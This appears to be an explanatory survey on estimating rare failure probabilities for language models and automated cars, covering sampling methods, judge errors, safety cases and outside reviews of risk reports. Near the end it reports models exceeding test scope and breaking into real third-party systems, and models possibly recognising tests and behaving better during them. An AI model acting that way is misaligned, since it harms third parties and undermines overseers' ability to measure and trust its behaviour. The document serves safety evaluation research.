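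The agreement is good evidence for probabilities of 10⁻³ and above, but weak for much smaller ones. A query with one harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples has a 95% confidence interval from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. The comparison also leaves out queries with no harmful answers among those samples. A query with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ therefore has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, its reference value is at least ten times too high. Some published estimates, such as 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for one query to Phi-4, are far too small for ordinary sampling to check.

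### Rare events with a known probability

Yang and colleagues tested their method on events whose probability they could calculate accurately, such as a particular token appearing anywhere in the output. To calculate this probability, they summed the model's probability of choosing the token at each step of an ordinary run, stopping if the token appeared, and averaged the sums over many runs. If the token has a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ at each of 50 steps, a run contributes 10⁻⁹ even though the token almost never appears. For the rarest events, the probabilities calculated this way had standard errors of about 1%.

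The tests covered more than 300 events and two models, GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. For single-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the training of the proposal. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16, for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷.

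A separate score guides the proposal's training and need not match the definition of failure. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, for example, the score could reward any delete command. A score that is too broad wastes samples on harmless runs, while one that is too narrow can steer the proposal away from some kinds of failure. The tests used informative scores, which may be harder to find for a vaguely defined harm.

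### Copying promising beginnings

A tester can also sample from the original model and spend more of the budget on partial answers that look likely to end in failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does this for the answers to a single prompt. Suppose one answer in 1,000 begins by complying with a harmful request, 10% of those answers turn out harmful, and answers that begin with a refusal never do. The true probability of a harmful answer is then 10⁻⁴.

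The tester starts 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and pauses after a few words. If one answer has begun to comply, the tester replaces it with 500 copies that share its weight, so each copy has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The tester also cuts the number of refusals from 999 to 500 but keeps their combined weight at 0.999. About 50 of the copies then end harmfully, which gives an estimate of 50 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁴ for the probability of a harmful answer. In 37% of tests no answer begins to comply and the estimate is zero, but the average over all tests equals the true probability.

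Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased no matter how the tester groups the partial answers, though a poor grouping makes it noisier. Their best versions group the partial answers first by the model's internal representations, which can give early signs of where an answer is heading, and later by a classifier's harm score for the text so far.

*Twisted sequential Monte Carlo* uses a learned value function for the same purpose. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a network ψ to predict the future outcome of a partial answer. After each token, they give every partial answer the weight

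[ p(token) / q(token) ] · ψ(text now) / ψ(text before),

and then copy or drop answers in proportion to these weights. Multiplying the average weights of all the steps gives the estimate. The true outcome, 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, replaces ψ at the last step, so the learned values cancel along each run. The best ψ is V itself, but the estimate is unbiased for any positive ψ.

A bad ψ can still make the method useless. In the example above, suppose ψ is wrongly 1 for refusals and 0.001 for answers that begin to comply. With 1,000 partial answers, the estimated failure probability still averages 10⁻⁴, but it is near 1 in about one test in 10,000 and zero in practically all the others.

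Liu and colleagues compared these methods on a small story-writing model, using a prompt that led to a toxic story with a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. They used 14,336 samples for each estimate and repeated each experiment 40 times. The last column shows each method's efficiency, which is the number of plain samples needed to match one of its samples. The efficiencies of plain sampling, twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the model variant are calculated with the formula that Liu and colleagues use for their own method.

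| Method | Mean estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation (× 10⁻⁵) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.94 | 1 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 0.47 |
| Importance sampling from a model variant | 1.67 | 3.72 | 0.63 |
| Weighted Ensemble, harm score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |
| Weighted Ensemble, representations then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 |

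Only the last method was more precise than plain sampling, and its standard deviation was still larger than the probability it was estimating. The paper also ranks the methods by how close their mean estimates came to the reference value, but that ranking means little because the reference comes from only about 13 toxic stories and even the best method's mean has a standard error of about 25%.

The main comparison on harmful queries to Llama-3.1-8B used 1,024 samples per estimate and covered three kinds of harm, with probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%. Estimates from the best version of Weighted Ensemble had less than half the standard deviation of those from plain sampling for the rarest kind, but were no better for the other two. These differences are uncertain because there were only five repeats.

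### Errors by the judge

All these methods estimate how often a judge flags an output. If μ is the true probability of harm, f the share of harmless outputs that the judge wrongly flags and m the share of harmful ones that it misses, the measured rate is

(1 − m) · μ + f · (1 − μ).

Suppose the true rate of harmful outputs, μ, is 10⁻⁴, and the judge catches every harmful output but also wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless ones, equal to one in 1,000. The measured rate is then about 1.1 × 10⁻³, eleven times the true rate. No sampling theorem corrects this error, because more samples only bring the estimate closer to 1.1 × 10⁻³. The tester could correct it by subtracting f, but estimating μ to within 10% requires knowing f to within 10⁻⁵. Measuring f that precisely would require checking about ten million harmless outputs by hand.

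Having people check the flagged outputs takes much less work. One in eleven is actually harmful, and about 1,000 checks would be enough to estimate that share to within 10%. If the outputs were drawn by importance sampling, the estimate must keep their weights. But checking flagged outputs cannot reveal harmful ones that the judge missed. If 1 in 10,000 unflagged outputs is harmful, people would have to read about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding even one.

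The judge used by Angell and colleagues must have been far better than the one in this example, at least on refusals. For 82% of the queries given to Olmo-3-7B, it flagged none of the 10,000 answers. If its false-alarm rate was the same for every query, that rate was probably no higher than about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Even at a rate of 10⁻⁵, a query with no harmful answers would have about a 10% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 samples. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that evades detection.

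Correcting the judge changes the definition of failure, and a proposal trained for the old definition may work poorly for the new one. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for counting a story as toxic, which raised the probability of a toxic story from 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.89 × 10⁻⁴, and reused the old samples to estimate the new probability. Weighted Ensemble gave estimates between 2.85 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.30 × 10⁻⁴. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave 1.13 × 10⁻⁴ and importance sampling from a model variant gave 1.21 × 10⁻⁴, both less than half the reference value of 2.89 × 10⁻⁴.

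### From one query to all queries

A developer cannot work out how often a model will cause harm in use from an accurate probability for one query. The rate of harm in deployment is the average of the per-query probabilities over all the queries users will send, and a few queries can account for most of it. Suppose one query in a million has a 10% chance of a harmful answer and every other query has a chance of 10⁻⁹. The deployment rate is then about 10⁻⁷. A test of 1,000 typical queries would almost certainly not include the dangerous one, so the estimated rate would be 10⁻⁹ even if the probability for each tested query were measured perfectly.

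Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful queries and found that rewording a query often changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.19.

They also tried to predict the worst case among new queries. If a share F(τ) of queries have a probability of harm of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

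1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if one query in 1,000 exceeds τ, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries exceeds it is 63%. The researchers estimated F from 30% of the paraphrases and predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. But they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every original query had paraphrases in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but doesn't show whether it can predict the effect of new topics.

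A forecast for many more queries than the test contained also needs an assumption about how F continues beyond the riskiest query observed. In 2025, Jones and colleagues made such forecasts with extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. According to Angell and colleagues, Jones's team avoided repeated sampling by using the probability of one fixed harmful output in place of the probability of any harmful output. Neither approach could predict the one-in-a-million query above if the test queries gave no sign of it.

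Conversations add another unknown, because the user's later messages depend on the model's answers. Angell and colleagues propose simulating the user. The simulated user's probabilities cancel out of the importance weights, which remain exact. But any difference between simulated and real users changes the quantity being estimated, and the weights cannot correct for that.

### Sampling the queries

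Some researchers estimate a probability over inputs directly. Wu and Hilton studied how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice, where the output is deterministic given the input. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares a new method with Wu and Hilton's on models of one, two and four layers. The probabilities lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and the reference values come from about 4.3 billion random inputs.

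Two of Wu and Hilton's methods use importance sampling over inputs. They can be unbiased, but for the rarest tokens they often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. A third method splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This assumption is wrong in general, and the method tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

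Parulekar and Liu instead fit a probability distribution to the activations and move samples through it in stages toward the rare event. They guide the samples using the difference between the target token's score and the highest score of any other token, which the model computes exactly. But the estimate also depends on the fitted distribution, so it is unbiased only if that distribution is right and the sampling within each stage is exact. They say that their estimates are not certified bounds.

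When the error measure treated overestimates and underestimates alike, their method was more accurate than the recombination method on two of the three model sizes and about equal on the third. When the measure penalised underestimates heavily, the recombination method did better because it tended to overestimate. Across the methods, the errors varied between tokens by 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, so an evaluator could not rely on that tendency as a safety margin for any particular token.

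These inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, unlike anything users write. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, also use artificial prompts, which they generate from random numbers. Their method needs only the model's responses, so they could apply it to the commercial models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as to ten open-weight models. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often a prompt triggers extremely long output and, on the open-weight models, repetitive output. The estimates varied considerably with how they generated the prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading these as rates in real use. They contrast their method with OpenAI's deployment simulation, which uses realistic conversations but cannot precisely measure sufficiently rare behaviour.

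## Which guarantees can a safety case rely on?

An estimated failure probability is useful to a regulator only if a safety case gives reasons to believe it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965. Car makers and health services now use them too. Since 2024, AI developers and government institutes have been adapting them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

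### From claim to evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this automated car stops in time for pedestrians at speeds up to 50 km/h". The evidence might be 500 track tests in which the car stopped. Engineers then argue that those tests support the claim, for instance because they covered the relevant speeds and lighting. They also state their assumptions, for example that customers' brakes will be as good as the test car's. A full case divides a broad claim into many smaller ones, each with its own argument and evidence.

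*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns the overall safety case for automated driving to the standard UL 4600, which calls for evidence-based arguments but does not prescribe particular methods. ISO 34502 provides a framework for scenario-based testing. According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), ISO 21448 defines how to measure the share of possible driving situations that the tests have covered.

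A safety case for frontier AI is meant to show that the probability of a catastrophe is below an acceptable threshold. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), which gives this definition, notes that no frontier company had yet published such a case. Researchers had published templates, however. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites one of them as an example of the claims-arguments-evidence format. This template sets out a "cyber inability" argument that the model can't cause serious harm through cyberattacks because it lacks the necessary skills.

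Feakins and colleagues object that this template gives evidence for the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument for why that evidence is enough. A safety case has the same gap if it cites a convergence theorem alongside a number from a neural network without showing that the theorem applies to that network.

### Three questions to ask of a guarantee

A reviewer can find such gaps by asking whether the guarantee holds for the system the developer built, whether anyone can check its assumptions, and whether there would be any sign if it failed.

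| Guarantee | Holds for the system built? | Can a reviewer check the assumptions? | Would a failure show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence with a table | Not if a network supplies the estimate | Yes | Divergence would, a wrong limit would not |
| Convergence with a neural network | Only under special conditions, such as extreme width | Mostly not | Divergence would, a wrong limit would not |
| Error bounds that assume completeness | Only if completeness and coverage hold | Tests can disprove completeness but not confirm it | No |
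| Unbiasedness of weighted runs | Yes, whatever network chose the runs | Yes, from the recorded probabilities | Not if the runs miss a kind of failure |
| Confidence bound from fresh runs | Yes | Yes for plain runs; weighted runs also need a ceiling on the weights | Not in a single test, but the evaluator sets the chance of it in advance |
| Accuracy on benchmarks | Only for systems similar to those in the benchmark | Partly, since nobody knows which differences matter | Not if failures are rare |

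The assumptions behind tabular convergence are the easiest to check, but they are false for most real systems. Unbiasedness holds for real systems, but it is mainly useful as a step in deriving a confidence bound.

The bound from fresh runs is the only guarantee in the table that a reviewer can accept without trusting the network.

### One claim argued twice

Suppose a developer claims that its automated car crashes in fewer than 1 in 100,000 unprotected left turns. The numbers here are made up. A flawed argument might run as follows:

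1. We trained a neural network to estimate the crash probability by bootstrapping in a simulator. Its estimate at the start of the turn is 2 × 10⁻⁶.
2. A published theorem proves that this update rule converges to the true probability. *The argument fails here, because the theorem assumes a separate table entry for every state.*
3. The true crash probability is therefore close to 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is below 10⁻⁵.

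The developer's data could look normal even if the network had settled on a value a hundredth of the true one, as fitted Q-evaluation did in the two-state example. With a real table the theorem would apply, but it still would not bound the error after a finite number of updates.

The repaired argument keeps the network but gives it a different job:

1. We used the network to find crashes and to train a proposal that produces them often. We then froze the proposal and set the training runs aside.
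2. Under the frozen proposal, no crash can have an importance weight above 0.001. This follows from the proposal's formula and from the assumption that if one combination of disturbances causes a crash, so does any more extreme one.
3. We fixed the number of fresh runs at 2,000 in advance. Half of them crashed, each with a weight of 10⁻⁵, which gives an estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁶.
4. By the empirical Bernstein bound, the crash probability in the simulator is below 9.6 × 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence.
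5. The simulator, its mix of traffic and its definition of a crash match the real conditions closely enough for the same limit to hold on the road.

If the network is badly trained, the bound will probably be too loose to support the claim, but it will still be valid. A reviewer should check the ceiling in step 2 most carefully. If the developer can't defend it, 300,000 fresh runs of ordinary simulated traffic without a crash would support the same claim without a ceiling. The network would then be useful only for finding faults for the engineers to fix before those runs began.

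Neither route shows that the claimed crash rate is acceptable. If 1,000 cars each made ten such turns a day, they would make 3.65 million turns a year, and a rate of 10⁻⁵ would mean about 36 crashes a year. Whether that is safe enough depends on how severe the crashes are and how often human drivers crash in the same place.

### Does the simulator match the road?

No theorem about estimators can support step 5, because it is not a statistical statement. DNV similarly says that its own certification method depends on the simulator or test setup reflecting the real system and on an appropriate choice of nominal distribution. It argues that a conditional guarantee is still valuable if the safety case states the conditions openly, so that others can challenge them.

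In the left-turn example, the condition is very strict. The upper limit of 9.6 × 10⁻⁶ is only 4% below the claimed 10⁻⁵, so the claim no longer follows if real turns are 5% more dangerous than simulated ones. Ten times as many runs would lower the limit to about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶. Even unlimited runs would lower it to just 5 × 10⁻⁶, so no number of runs could support the claim if the simulator understates the risk by more than a factor of two.

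*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of how driving simulators differ from reality. Simulators create false confidence when they are too benign and produce failures that never happen on the road when they are too harsh. The review cites studies in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system, and others in which only some simulated failures also occurred on the physical vehicle.

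Of the 235 studies, 76% address ways to narrow the gap. Only 61 report more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. This matters because a more realistic camera image does not by itself make a simulated crash rate more accurate. Agreement between two simulators is also weak evidence if both use the same model of how tyres grip a wet road.

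Developers can compare a simulator with reality on events common enough to measure, such as braking distances or the gaps that drivers accept, but they can't check the crash rate this way before release. After release, the fleet of 1,000 cars would make 300,000 turns in a month, enough to support the claim if none ended in a crash. But if the true rate were 10⁻⁴, ten times the claimed one, the fleet would have about 30 crashes that month.

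### Will conditions stay the same?

A failure probability is an average over the conditions in the nominal distribution, so it changes when those conditions become more or less common. Suppose the simulated crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ is based on 10% of turns being on wet roads, where a crash is 20 times as likely as on dry ones. In a city where 40% of turns are on wet roads, the same car would have a crash rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, well above the claimed limit.

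A safety case can report results for wet and dry roads separately, so that a reviewer can recalculate the total for a new city. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* reports its results separately for each part of the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. With importance sampling, the evaluator can also reweight the old runs, if those runs include enough wet roads.

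Some conditions never occur in the nominal distribution. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* assumes that every run starts inside the set the evaluator wants to certify. Its bound does not cover a car that starts outside that set, such as one that starts too close to the car in front.

Software updates change the system, so a bound for the old version does not strictly apply to the new one. Repeating the whole test after every update is expensive. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a conservative Bayesian framework for carrying over some of the evidence from earlier operation. Such a method needs an assumption about how much worse the system could have become, which the safety case must also justify.

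### Does the test count every kind of failure?

An estimator counts only what its designers defined as failure. If the left-turn test counts collisions but not cases where the car forces a cyclist off the road, even a perfect estimate leaves out part of the risk.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked the language model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. A score that recorded only whether the model found the data would have omitted this behaviour in all nine runs.

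The same test shows why a claim should state the test conditions. Nine out of 43 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 36%. But the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. The interval therefore applies only to that setup and task and doesn't estimate how often the model would do such things for ordinary users.

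### Does the system behave the same when tested?

Braking software normally can't tell a test from a real drive, but some systems can. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run cleaner during them. A language model may notice signs of a test without being programmed to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its assessment, since the company's models may notice tests more often than it believes.

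If a model recognised 99% of its tests as tests and never misbehaved in those, its measured failure rate would be a hundredth of the rate in situations it took to be real. More runs would narrow the confidence interval without correcting this error.

Testers can also be mistaken about their own test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet, and the models broke into real third-party systems. Anthropic's first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set with internet access that contained one of the four incidents. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. A safety case that assumes the test environment is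 isolated therefore needs separate evidence for that assumption.

### How much can evidence without a theorem support?

Engineers disagree about whether a safety case needs a formal guarantee for each estimate, or whether a good record and agreement between methods are enough.

The experiments give some support to those who rely on a method's good record. In the rare left turn, the scaled method of Xu and colleagues, which has no convergence proof, came far closer to the true crash rate than the two methods that used a table. A formal guarantee may also be unavailable for the risks that matter most. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a proposal by Buhl and colleagues to rely on capability evaluations in the short term, with mathematical models and formal proofs as possible evidence later.

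Some critics go further and doubt the value of structured safety cases. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for outsiders to verify companies' claims. She sees a greater need for many more concrete findings, published in enough detail for other scientists to judge them.

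DNV writes that an assurance argument needs more precise statements than "we tested a lot". A good test record is particularly weak support for claims about rare failures. Suppose an estimation method came within a factor of two of the truth on all of 20 benchmark problems. At 95% confidence, it could still be wrong by more than that on up to 14% of similar problems. Reducing this figure to 1% would take about 300 problems with known answers, and the result would apply to the next system only if that system resembled them.

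A confidence bound also leaves some doubt, but reducing it takes much less effort. Limiting the failure probability to 10⁻⁵ requires about 300,000 failure-free runs at 95% confidence and about 690,000 at 99.9%.

Agreement between methods helps only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. The ten repeats of Corso and colleagues' single proposal agreed closely only because they all missed the same failures. By contrast, when a weighted estimate agrees with a plain simulation that contains dozens of failures, as in Feng and colleagues' highway test, that is strong evidence that the estimate is accurate for the more common kinds of failure.

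The sceptics of unproven estimates therefore have the better case when a system is easy to simulate, because developers can obtain a checkable bound and have little excuse for leaving it out. But a safety case should not rely only on a bound from tests. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced its hazards throughout development, not merely because it did not crash in tests. They criticise safety cases for frontier AI for concentrating on tests of the finished model.

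### An outside review of a risk report

Nobody can estimate the risk of a catastrophe caused by frontier AI by drawing 300,000 independent runs and counting the failures, so developers have to argue from indirect evidence. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 makes a longer argument about misalignment, with eight main claims.

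One of these claims is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four lines of evidence support it: experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately trained models badly, an analysis of the actual training, and tests of the finished models. Anthropic judges that each one alone shows such misalignment to be only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into a stronger conclusion is reasonable if they are unlikely to be wrong together. Two checks that each miss a misaligned model 10% of the time will both miss it 1% of the time if their errors are independent. If they fail in the same cases, because the model recognises that it is being tested, both will miss it 10% of the time.

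Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so by the test above, a failure of the argument might go undetected.

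Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions before publication.

An argument from limited capabilities also becomes weaker as models improve. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release, but could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities from the results. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. In November, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low, but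 found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

That later review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is based on much more non-public data, but readers can't check most of it. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.
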